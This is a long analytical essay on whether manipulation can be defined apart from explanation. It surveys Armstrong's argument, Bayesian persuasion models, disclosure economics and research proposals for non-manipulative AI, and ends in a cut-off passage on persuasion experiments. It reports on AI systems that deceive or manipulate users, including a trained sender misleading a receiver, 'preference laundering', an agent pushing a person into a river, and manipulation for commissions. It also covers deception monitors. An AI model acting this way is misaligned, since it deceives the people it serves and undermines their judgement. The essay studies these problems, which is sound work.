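A rule against lying would be much easier to enforce than any of these definitions, since an observer can often check a statement without knowing why someone made it. The surgeon who puts the survival rate at 99% would break such a rule. Jack, who brings up the layoffs to make Jill anxious, and the dinner guest who gets the chemist talking about work would not, because they say only true things. A stricter rule could require speakers to include everything important, or to leave listeners better informed. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that these stricter rules don't separate manipulation from explanation either.

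### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong was answering a reader he calls David, who thought it reasonable to assume that manipulation can be specified tolerably well, at least in principle. Armstrong had once leaned the same way. He begins by arguing that most AI systems, including friendly ones, will be tempted to manipulate people. A system that needs people to do something has a reason to influence what they do. A friendly system also aims to make people happy, so it has a reason to influence how they feel. Good intentions therefore won't remove the temptation, and anyone who wants to forbid manipulation has to say how it differs from explanation.

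He then imagines a speaker with entirely good intentions who is cleverer than the listener and has something important to tell her.

1. To explain the matter, the speaker has to simplify it, leave out details (including some that are arguably relevant), stress whatever helps her follow and play down whatever would confuse her.
2. A smart manipulator does the same sorts of things.
3. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two. It is possible to manipulate someone with true statements alone, and even a speaker who has to tell the whole truth can still choose the order.
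4. The only difference left seems to be whether the listener understands the situation better at the end.
5. Understanding is hard to measure, and if designers reward a system for producing it, they are rewarding the system for aiming at a particular state of mind. Armstrong describes this as rewarding it for manipulating us.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because two people can do the same sort of thing in different ways. If one surgeon leaves out the brand of suture and another leaves out the fact that patients who decline the operation do nearly as well, any other surgeon could tell which omission matters. This doesn't refute Armstrong, who has in mind a speaker that knows more than whoever is checking it, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the checker's ignorance and less from the concept of manipulation.

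The last step uses "manipulation" unusually broadly. If aiming to change someone's state of mind were enough for manipulation, all teaching would be manipulation, and Armstrong acknowledges that people normally judge manipulation by the means used. The step makes more sense as a warning about incentives, since a system rewarded for its listeners' scores on a test of understanding will use whatever raises those scores. Designers can't easily avoid this risk by building a system indifferent to what its listeners end up believing, because, as Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, such a system would probably be no good at explaining anything new.

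Armstrong thinks there are two ways to reduce manipulation. People can ban particular manipulative practices, which should work best on a system too limited to find substitutes. Designers can also bring the system's values closer to ours, so that it has less need to manipulate us and can do it more mildly. He thinks the two together, perhaps with some physical constraints, might make a system very unlikely to manipulate people much. But the second requires designers to get human values at least partly right first. David's question came up in a discussion of whether designers could define things like manipulation without doing that, and Armstrong's answer is that they probably can't.

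### What teachers can measure

One commenter asked whether, on Armstrong's terms, a teacher who wants a student to understand something is manipulating the student. Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination, and that we have to rely on some of our own values to deny this. He added that people who understand more tend to become more individualistic and less respectful of traditional practices. He likes those changes, but he can see why people with different values would object.

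The commenter pointed out that this was now a different argument, since explanation may change people's values as a side effect and still be definable. Armstrong largely agreed. He thought explanation could be defined, but said he was not confident that anyone could define explanation *with no manipulation*. This is a much weaker claim than saying there is no boundary between explanation and manipulation.

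Teachers test understanding by setting problems that their pupils haven't seen before. Another commenter had a similar test in mind for AI systems, which would check whether people could make correct predictions after hearing an explanation. He considered false understanding the easier part of the problem and worried more about a system that exploits conflicts within a person, for example by drawing her attention to some of her motives and away from others. She might still pass any test on the facts. Such a test also needs an examiner who knows the answers, and people will most want explanations from AI systems on questions where no such examiner exists.

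The commenter who had asked about teachers also suggested borrowing an idea from computer security. A system can accept everything except known threats, or it can reject everything except what someone has approved, and the second approach is usually safer. Similarly, it may be easier to define permitted explanations than to list every improper way of influencing people. A hospital could require surgeons to work from an approved leaflet that gives both rates and describes what happens without the operation. That would block many tricks that nobody had thought to ban, but it would also stop a surgeon from helping a confused patient with a comparison that isn't in the leaflet. This drawback would be greater for an AI system whose main use is to explain things that nobody has explained before.

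David replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail, and that it is much harder to show that no specification exists. This seems right. But David also thought Armstrong had been too generous to one of those attempts, the idea that an explanation leaves the listener with a better understanding, and he gave a small numerical example to show why.

### A gambler who learns something true

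A two-armed bandit is a standard problem in statistics, named after the slot machine. A gambler chooses between two levers, or arms, without knowing what either pays on average. In David's example, her beliefs about the average payouts are normal distributions with a variance of 1, centred on 1 for the first arm and 2 for the second. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both arms but ranks them correctly, so she pulls the second, the better one.

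Now someone shows her genuine payouts from the second arm and none from the first. Her estimate for the second arm falls towards 2/3 while her estimate for the first stays at 1. She eventually switches to the first arm, which is worse.

It doesn't take many payouts. Suppose that individual payouts vary around the true average with a variance of 1, and that the ones she sees average exactly 2/3. After n of them, her estimate for the second arm is

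(2 + n × 2/3) / (1 + n).

After three payouts this is exactly 1, and the arms look equally good. After four it is 0.93, so she switches and from then on loses an average of 1/6 per pull.

Her beliefs have improved by any ordinary measure. Her estimate for the second arm was too high by 1.33 and is now too high by 0.27, while her estimate for the first arm is no worse than before. But she is wrong about which arm pays more, which was all she needed to know. An examiner could catch this by asking her which arm pays more, but only if the examiner knew both the right answer and what decision she was facing.

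If she keeps playing, she will probably discover the mistake after a pull or two, because a single typical payout from the first arm would lower her estimate of it to 0.75 and she would switch back to the second. A patient who has consented to an operation can't correct her choice this way, because she can't try the alternative afterwards.

The example is also a problem for another proposal from the comments. A system might choose which facts to share by estimating how much the listener would gain from learning them, given a rough model of her beliefs and preferences. It would then not need to aim at any particular state of mind. David objected that this expected gain is calculated from the listener's own beliefs, including the mistaken ones, and can never be negative. By that measure, the second arm's payouts are well worth showing to the gambler, because for all she knows they will reveal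 that she should switch.

David thought that showing her these payouts should count as manipulation if someone did it intentionally. A friend who had only watched the second arm might show her the same four payouts in good faith, and the gambler takes them at face value either way. She might reason differently if she knew that her informant had watched both arms and earned a commission on the first, since she could then ask why she was shown no payouts from it. Economists have studied listeners who ask such questions and found that the answer depends heavily on what the speaker knows and what the listener can check.

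### The prosecutor's choice of test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a speaker can gain by controlling the evidence when the listener is perfectly rational and knows what the speaker wants. ("Bayesian" refers to the probability rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence.) Their main example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case.

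The prosecutor cannot lie or hide anything, because the law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation. But he chooses which witnesses to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. He makes these choices before he knows the results.

If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for 3/7 of innocent defendants. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

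0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

This is just enough, so she convicts. She ends up convicting 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

Suppose the prosecutor could order a DNA test but orders a blood-group test instead, and 43% of innocent people share the culprit's blood group. He truthfully reports that the defendant's blood group matches. The judge knows how common the blood group is and why he didn't order the DNA test. For every 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

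| Investigation | Convictions | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The probabilities of guilt that the judge assigns must average out to 30%, where she started, but the prosecutor can choose how they are spread across cases. He lets her become certain that 40 of every 100 defendants are innocent, and loses nothing because she would have acquitted them anyway. This lets him raise the probability she assigns to the guilt of the other 60 to exactly 50%, which is enough for her to convict. The method works because she convicts only when the probability reaches a threshold. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, he would gain nothing from it. If she convicted only at 90%, he could get at most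 a third of defendants convicted, and only one in ten of those would be innocent.

The prosecutor's statements are all true, and they make the judge's beliefs more accurate, reducing the average squared error in her probability of guilt from 0.21 to 0.15. Yet she reaches no more correct verdicts than if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone. In the gambler's case, true statements and more accurate beliefs led to a worse decision. So a test that checks only whether each sentence is true, or only whether the listener's beliefs have become more accurate, can pass a speaker who has not improved the listener's decisions or has even made them worse.

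Knowing how the investigation works gives the judge some protection, because on average she can't do worse than she would with no evidence. If she instead took every match as proof of guilt, the prosecutor could order a test that everyone matches, and she would convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. Surgeon B's statement that 90% survive is like that test, because every patient hears it.

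Philosophers could disagree about whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. He hides nothing from her, so he would not count as manipulating her on the hidden-influence account. On Klenk's account he clearly does manipulate her, since he picks the blood test for its effect on convictions and not because it shows her who is guilty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that they give the speaker an unusual power to commit in advance to reporting whatever he finds. They think this is a fair approximation in some settings. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals won't consider a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. The results also hold if the prosecutor can withhold findings, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he does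 say. Since commitment can only help a speaker, no prosecutor could get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants, whatever the rules of communication.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a speaker who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and report only the results that suit him. The listener doesn't know how many more he can run. If she is uncertain enough about this, and he would be tempted to pick among the results, he can no longer get the full benefit of persuasion because she can't trust his good news.

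### Reading silence

Thirty years earlier, economists had reached almost the opposite conclusion about speakers who already know the truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist whose customers each buy from him only once. Such a seller has a strong incentive to mislead. He can't lie, because buyers can check his claims after the sale and hold him to them, but he can be as vague as he likes.

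Suppose a seller has boxes that each hold 0 to 100 apples, and he knows how many are in each. He can print the exact number on a box, print nothing, or print something true but vague, such as "at least six apples". Grossman argues that a rational buyer will take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples in the box would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, so the seller can do no better than to print the exact number.

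Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't falsify it. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never settle for a report that makes the product look worse than it is. But a rational buyer who understands how he chooses his reports will be right about the product on average. Since her opinion of the product is never too low and is right on average, it can never be too high either.

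This kind of reasoning would protect the gambler. If she knows that her informant has watched both arms and profits when she pulls the first, she knows he would have shown her any payouts that made the first arm look good. Since he shows her none, she can assume that the first arm paid poorly, and she stays with the second.

A judge who draws inferences from silence would also stop a prosecutor who already knew who was guilty from winning extra convictions. The prosecutor would prove guilt in the 30 cases where he could, and the judge would treat his silence in the other 70 as a sign of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gets twice as many convictions because he chooses tests that leave him unsure who is guilty. When he orders a blood test instead of a DNA test, he has no DNA result to hide, so the judge can't infer anything when he doesn't mention one.

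### Where scepticism stops working

Fairly demanding conditions must hold before a sceptical listener can make a speaker disclose everything he knows. One is that she must know he has something to disclose. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can detect withholding and can in effect verify a statement such as "I have told you everything I know". Without that assumption, a speaker who is withholding information can pass as ignorant. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and the seller has a 50% chance of holding an inspection report. He shows the report if it is favourable and otherwise says nothing. A buyer who hears nothing can't tell whether he is hiding a bad report or never had one, and should put the chance that the car is good at one in three. A seller with a bad report therefore does better than he would if she knew he had a report.

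The listener's options also matter. Grossman's seller gets a little more money for every extra apple, so he always has a reason to be more precise. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that this reason can disappear when the buyer has only a few options, such as buying or not buying. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the price is fixed, and a buyer will pay it if she expects at least 60 apples. The seller labels every box with 20 or more apples "at least 20 apples". Those boxes contain 60 apples on average, so she buys. A seller with 100 apples gains nothing by saying so, because she buys anyway. About 80% of boxes sell this way, compared with 41% if she knew each box's contents.

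Titova and Zhang show that when the listener has two options and the facts vary along a continuous scale, a speaker limited to verifiable statements can often do as well as one who can commit in advance. This doesn't work in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, where the defendant is either guilty or innocent and there are no intermediate cases to group together. Consent to surgery looks more like the boxes of apples, because the patient has to say yes or no and her prospects can fall anywhere between excellent and terrible.

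The condition that matters most for explanation is that the listener can take everything in. Grossman sets aside cases where information is hard to communicate, such as a doctor who would need to give a patient something like four years of medical training to explain his own contribution to the study of ulcers. Milgrom includes a simple version of the problem, in which the buyer can absorb only k pieces of data and the salesman has more than k. There is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer expects this and assumes that everything the salesman left out is no more favourable than the least favourable piece she saw.

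Suppose a kettle has ten customer ratings: 9, 8, 8, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The average is 4.2, but a buyer has time to read only three, and the salesman shows her the 9 and the two 8s. If she treats these as typical, she expects an average of about 8.3. If she reasons as Milgrom's buyer does, she isn't fooled, but she learns only that the other seven are no higher than 8, and has to guess their values from what she knows about kettles.

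A friend who wanted her to get the right idea might show her 8, 3 and 2, which average 4.3. But if she mistakes the friend for a salesman, she will assume that the other seven ratings are 2 or lower, and that the overall average is at most 2.7. A friend who expects this much suspicion may do better to show her the best three ratings, as the salesman would. Armstrong's observation that explainers and manipulators select in the same way would then be true of the actual messages, partly because the listener is cautious.

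Scepticism also requires the listener to know which way the speaker is biased. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary for bringing out all the relevant facts if the listener is strategically sophisticated, well informed about the relevant variables and aware of what each party wants. If she is unsophisticated or badly informed, competition generally isn't enough to protect her. Knowing how the first surgeon is paid may therefore help a confused patient more than a second opinion would.

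Most advisers are harder to interpret than Grossman's seller because they want to inform people as well as persuade them. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models a sender with both motives and finds that even a small desire to persuade can greatly reduce how much the receiver learns if the sender can't commit to a way of choosing what to report. In the case of the two surgeons, a patient's doubt about motives similarly limits how much A can tell her, and it benefits B. If half of all surgeons are like A and half are like B, and she can't tell which kind she has, hearing that 90% survive should raise her confidence in the operation only to 59%, instead of the 75% that would be justified if she knew A was speaking.

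## Attempts to define non-manipulation for an AI system

The designers of an AI system have some control over what it aims for, so if they could define manipulation exactly, they could train the system to avoid it. Steven Byrnes bases his doubts that anyone can define it that precisely on his 2026 review of existing proposals, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He was looking for what another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, calls a "True Name", a definition exact enough to hold up when a very capable system searches for ways around it.

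An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. An accountant tells an AI system that she once thought of teaching. The system replies, truthfully, that the secondary school in her town has had no maths teacher since the spring. After two weeks' thought, she resigns and retrains as a teacher. Most people would say that the system gave her useful information. They might reconsider if they learned that the company running it earns a commission from a teacher-training college, or that the system chose this fact from hundreds because it was the most likely to make her resign.

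### Where the ordinary distinction comes from

Byrnes thinks the difference between counsel and manipulation seems obvious because people picture the self as the uncaused source of its own wants. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob and say he manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, we trace it no further than Ahmed, even though wants have causes too. An accountant's wants might come from her upbringing, a dull year at work and a sentence she read on a screen, and nothing in that chain marks where her free will takes over. Byrnes adds that whether people call an influence counsel or manipulation tends to depend on whether they approve of it.

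Byrnes worries that a system that predicts people well will have little use for this picture. A programmer writing interface code doesn't wonder whether she is letting the software make up its own mind, and a system that could foresee the accountant's response to every possible sentence might treat the accountant much as the programmer treats the software. Human experts at influence offer little reassurance, since by his account they mostly use what they know and call it inspiration or leadership.

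Some commenters replied that manipulation can be described without mentioning free will. In one commenter's version, A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on them in a way that serves A. This definition covers only deception, but it doesn't rely on uncaused choices. Byrnes answered that he had brought up free will to show that a definition might not exist, and that his case rests mainly on the failure of the particular proposals. That seems right, because a concept can be confused while a similar one is sound. Byrnes himself says that intuitive physics is wrong in places, yet many of its ideas have rough counterparts in real physics.

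Wentworth gives a reason to expect that a definition exists. He argues that a general intelligence solves a problem by assigning pieces of it to different parts of itself, and that it would make little progress if the part working on one piece kept overwriting the goals of the others. He concludes that any such system must contain some working form of non-manipulation, though he admits that this doesn't show what the form is. Byrnes doubts that human minds divide up so neatly, since someone drying a sweater to wear tonight still has the evening in mind, which is enough to stop her from shrinking it.

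### What she would have wanted anyway

Max Harms works on corrigibility, the design of AI systems that let people correct them and switch them off. In 2024 he proposed, as a stopgap, to compare a person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. He built this into a score for the AI's policy π:

score(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

V stands for the person's values and π₀ for the policy of doing nothing. The first factor measures how much the AI increases the person's power to shape the world through her actions. The second is 1 if the AI leaves her likely values unchanged, and it falls towards 0 the more they change.

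Suppose that the accountant, left alone, has an 80% chance of valuing security above usefulness, and that a conversation with the AI would reduce this to 50%. Harms doesn't say how to measure similarity, but if we use the overlap between the two distributions, the similarity is 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7. To match the overall score of a policy that left her values alone, the AI would need an empowerment score 43% higher. The penalty would be the same whether the AI had changed her values with a good book or by wearing her down. Harms recognises the problem. The rule would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy, and he says that he knows of no better formula. He later discarded the whole score for a different reason, because an AI could do well on the empowerment factor while making the world terrible by almost anyone's standards.

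Byrnes thought that Harms had understated the problem, because even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that his rule protects terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, but allows the person's plans to change. For example, when he was driving home and found a road closed by an accident, he took a detour but still wanted to get home. Under his rule, an AI may tell him that a store is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs that change how much he cares about pigs.

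This answers the objection, and Byrnes amended his post to say that he may have overstated it. But the rule now depends on a boundary that is hard to locate in disputed cases. If the accountant always wanted useful work, the vacancy is like the closed road. If the thought of children without a teacher made her care about something new, it is like the pigs, and the rule counts against the AI even though nobody misled her. She may not know which of these happened. A lie that the store is closed would change a plan but not terminal values, so only the empowerment factor could count against it.

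The rule also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the local paper was about to report the vacancy, the rule allows the AI's remark because it makes no difference. If a cult was about to recruit the accountant, the rule would penalise an AI for warning her, because the warning would move her away from the values she would otherwise have had. Harms accepts this criticism and suggests comparing the AI with one that pauses only for a moment, instead of one that never acts.

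Designers of recommender systems, which select what people see online, have the same trouble choosing a baseline. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses methods that compare how users' preferences shift with how they would have shifted "naturally", without the recommender. But "without the recommender" could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. If users would have become more polarised anyway, someone also has to decide whether that outcome is worth preserving.

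### What she would conclude on reflection

Another baseline is what the person would conclude given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI counsels her if it moves her towards those conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but worries that unlimited reflection might have no definite result or might drive a person mad, and that many people might not arrive at true beliefs. Another of Byrnes's worries is that an AI working towards her idealised conclusions might not accept correction from her as she is now.

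Under the rule, only the direction of the influence matters, too. If the accountant would choose teaching after ideal reflection, then an AI that persuaded her to choose it by making up a vacancy counts as having counselled her.

One of Byrnes's readers summarised, with low confidence, a more elaborate proposal from the Alignment Research Center. The AI would consider the long-term future selves a person could become under each action open to it, and would take an action only if those selves approved of it on the whole. Suppose the AI could show someone an irresistible advertisement for paperclips. The self who saw it would approve, but the others could ask an honest AI about that future, learn that it was full of paperclips, and object. In the accountant's case, the future teacher and the future accountant would probably both be glad that the AI mentioned the vacancy. The weak point is how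 to weight the selves. Suppose one powerful experience would make someone care much more about cats than dogs, and nothing would push her the other way. Giving equal weight to the futures with and without that experience might move her half the distance, but other weights are just as easy to defend.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, prefers to ask which changes of mind are legitimate. He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, usually written as

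P_now(A | P_later(A) = p) = p.

If I learn that I will be 70% sure of something tomorrow, I should be 70% sure of it today. This principle fails if I expect to be drunk or gaslit tomorrow. Demski calls a change of mind legitimate when the principle holds. This explains why someone may refuse heroin even though she predicts she would enjoy it and want more. The AI would also not count as manipulative if the accountant, before the conversation, would have trusted the judgement of the teacher she would become. Demski concedes that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and that the answer may be as complicated as human values.

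### No stake in the outcome

A different approach restricts the AI's reasons for what it says, whatever the accountant ends up wanting. The AI may inform her, but it may not choose its words for their effect on her desires. It may make the remark about the vacancy if it would have done so whatever it expected her to do, but not to get her to resign. Byrnes says this fits ordinary intuitions well.

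Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a mathematical version. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Leaving out the notation for later actions, the system chooses an action a to maximise

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

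where U is its total reward and Z_ā is the state the delicate part would have reached if the system had taken some default action ā. If the accountant's wishes about work are delicate, the system calculates its reward as though they had developed without the remark. A commission on her enrolment then gives it no reason to make her want to enrol. It can still respond to her wishes, so if she decides to teach for her own reasons, it can help her apply.

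Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with the new objective calculates as though the person will stay put, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

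Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which they say is hard to prove. They imagine a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising.

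Byrnes again objects that an indifferent AI would explain things badly. He would prefer an AI that acts like a disagreeable nerd, one that notices where people are confused and keeps looking for better ways to correct them, even if this changes their desires along with their beliefs.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simple game. A sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a message to a receiver, who bets on what the number is. The sender normally gains when the receiver is right, but one time in ten it can gain more by making the receiver bet on the wrong number. With ordinary training, the sender learns to mislead on those occasions. A path-specific objective that cuts the link from the message to the bet prevents this, but the sender then doesn't learn to communicate honestly either, because influencing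 the receiver was its only way to score.

Sahbane and colleagues did better with a narrower rule, against deception only. On their definition, a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if

1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision,
2. the receiver has a false belief about the proposition, and
3. the sender does not believe it.

All of this is defined by behaviour. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it, and would act differently if it had observed the opposite. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been content with another policy had that outcome been guaranteed. During training, a monitor tested each new policy in every possible situation and rejected it if it was deceptive. The sender learned to report the number honestly every time. But these games are tiny, with a single round and a receiver who never adapts, and checking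 every situation may be impossible in anything larger. Someone must also specify which proposition to check. The remark to the accountant passes if the monitor checks only the proposition that the post is vacant, even though she may now falsely believe that it is permanent.

One of Byrnes's readers proposed a compromise in which the AI would aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not to reach any particular conclusion. It could make sure the accountant knew about the pay, the hours and the vacancy, and be indifferent to whether she resigned. This is a good answer to Byrnes, because the accountant's wishes could change as a side effect, without the AI aiming to change them. But the compromise doesn't say which evidence to explain, and the gambler who saw four genuine payouts understood them fully and still switched to the worse arm.

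### Small effects and more power

Some researchers hope to prevent manipulation by limiting an AI's overall impact, since changing a person's goals tends to have large consequences. Byrnes replies that good advice has large consequences too. Changing careers has a big effect on an accountant whether or not she is right to do it, so under this rule the AI would do better to say nothing. The rule might also allow small manipulations, such as nudging her towards a slightly worse brand of coffee every morning.

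Jacob Cannell proposed nearly the reverse, that an AI should maximise human empowerment, or people's ability to achieve whatever they may want. Byrnes took him to mean that an AI would learn to avoid being manipulated and then protect people in the same way. Byrnes objected that a system with a fixed goal only has to keep that goal, while people are still finding out what they want and care how they find it out.

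Cannell replied in the comments that this wasn't quite what he meant, and that the passage Byrnes had quoted was about technicalities in defining empowerment. But he agreed that the manipulability of human desires complicates any approach to alignment. He also wrote that an AI maximising people's empowerment could find that manipulating them was the best way to empower them, much as parents sometimes manipulate their children. For example, if accountancy leaves a person with more money and more options than teaching, an AI that maximises her empowerment has a reason not to tell her about the teaching vacancy.

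### Leaving it to people's own judgement

Under the remaining rule in Byrnes's review, the AI learns from people which kinds of influence they consider good or bad and uses only the good ones, so the rule needs no definition of manipulation. Byrnes expects anyone who works on language models to see this as the obvious solution. He offers no opinion on those models, as his own subject is future AI systems that learn and want things roughly as brains do. He adds that people should judge the influence beforehand, because a successfully brainwashed person will be glad of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking both before and after. For example, Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. If asked beforehand, the accountant would probably have said that she wanted to hear about vacancies.

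But people's judgement can shift as well. An AI with some other goal could change the accountant's standards gradually, with each step acceptable by the standards the accountant holds at the time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to describe a system encoding its own objectives in users' preferences over many interactions while appearing to serve their wishes.

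Two readers disagreed about whether disclosure would help. One would instruct the AI to report anything the user might consider manipulative, so that the user could veto it. The other expected a clever system to find influence that the user wouldn't object to during the conversation but would condemn if she could watch it from outside. The first replied that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to apply the user's standard. Their remaining disagreement was about whether training can produce such an AI, which a better definition wouldn't settle.

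Stuart Armstrong's *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) tries to protect the process by which an AI learns what people prefer. He calls that process unriggable if the AI can't change what it expects to learn:

E[R | a] = E[R | b] for any actions a and b,

where R is the goal the AI will end up with. Suppose that a hidden coin decides its goal. Looking at the coin is allowed, because heads and tails remain equally likely until it looks. Turning the coin to heads is not. By this standard, an AI that will adopt whatever career goal the accountant states next month is rigging the process if it mentions the vacancy now. Armstrong's remedy is to use the answer she would have given if asked at once. But this protects the AI's goal better than it protects her. A commenter pointed out that if the goal is permanently fixed as making the teacher smile, nothing can rig it, and the AI has every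 reason to drug the teacher.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues offer four concepts that could be used to build a definition, rather than a single rule. The accountant's case shows what each concept would require.

| Concept | When it applies to the accountant's AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing her mind raises the reward the system gets in training | Systems can ignore an incentive, or copy manipulation from their training text without one |
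| Intent | The system chose the remark by reasoning or planning about its effect | The system's goals and its picture of the world are hard to read |
| Covertness | She doesn't realise how the system is trying to change her | It is unclear how much she has to know |
| Harm | She is worse off than if the system had said nothing | Someone has to decide what is good for her |

Incentives are the easiest to define precisely. Researchers draw a diagram of what affects what. The system has an incentive to control the accountant's wishes if a path in the diagram runs from the system's action through those wishes to its reward, as it does when there is a commission.

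Definitions of manipulation give odd results if they leave out harm or intent, or if they require falsehood. Some researchers leave out harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation. That would include a tutoring program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning, which has to change what students believe to be useful. Without intent, a definition would include a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out random actions. A definition that required falsehood would exclude someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells her about real, recent crashes.

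Whether the AI manipulates the accountant depends mostly on its intent, and the available definitions of intent disagree about her case. Carroll and colleagues quote Henry Ashton's, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees it and benefits from it. An AI that answers her question honestly and happens to earn a commission meets all four conditions. Sahbane and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the AI intends her enrolment only if it would have been content to say something else had she been certain to enrol anyway. An honest answerer would have mentioned the vacancy regardless, so it didn't make the remark in order to enrol her.

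### Work since 2025

Recent papers mostly use working definitions that suit an experiment or a law. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, defines it as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. If the accountant's AI was secretly working for a commission, its conduct probably counts as manipulation under the first definition, but probably not under the second, because she had a true fact and a fortnight to think.

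*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways the law could attribute intent to an AI system. A court could look at the designers' aims, the product's purpose or the user's intention. It could also ask whether the effect was foreseeable, which is closer to a test for negligence. The court would then not need to establish what the system itself intended, but foreseeability alone would not distinguish manipulation from honest advice, since honest careers advice often foreseeably leads people to change careers.

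In the more theoretical *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people's preferences change through interaction, including interaction with AI, so there are no fixed preferences for an AI to leave alone. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They want designers to govern how these develop by requiring, among other things, that the person endorses the changes on reflection and that the system's influence stays within limits. This proposal combines several of the rules Byrnes reviewed and has the same problems with baselines and reflection. However, its division of preferences suits the case of the accountant, whose goals, identity and values may all have changed by different amounts.

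*Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses the narrower problem of converting nearly any goal into one that accepts corrections. The AI pursues the reward it would expect if it could block changes to its goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by blocking them. This should remove one motive for manipulating people, avoiding correction, but not others, such as earning a commission on teacher training.

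## What makes conversational AI persuasive

The proposals in Byrnes's review would restrict how an AI system may influence people, so it matters how current systems change minds. A chatbot might give information, tailor its case to the individual, play on emotions or conceal its purpose. In experiments on political opinions, giving information has mattered most, provided that false statements count as information. Most people would find the other three methods more suspicious.

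### Which changes make a model more persuasive

The largest experiments come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and several universities. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated statements about a political issue, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and, compared with the control group, typically moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

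Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of making language models more persuasive. They also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using another language model whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Up, if later training is the same |
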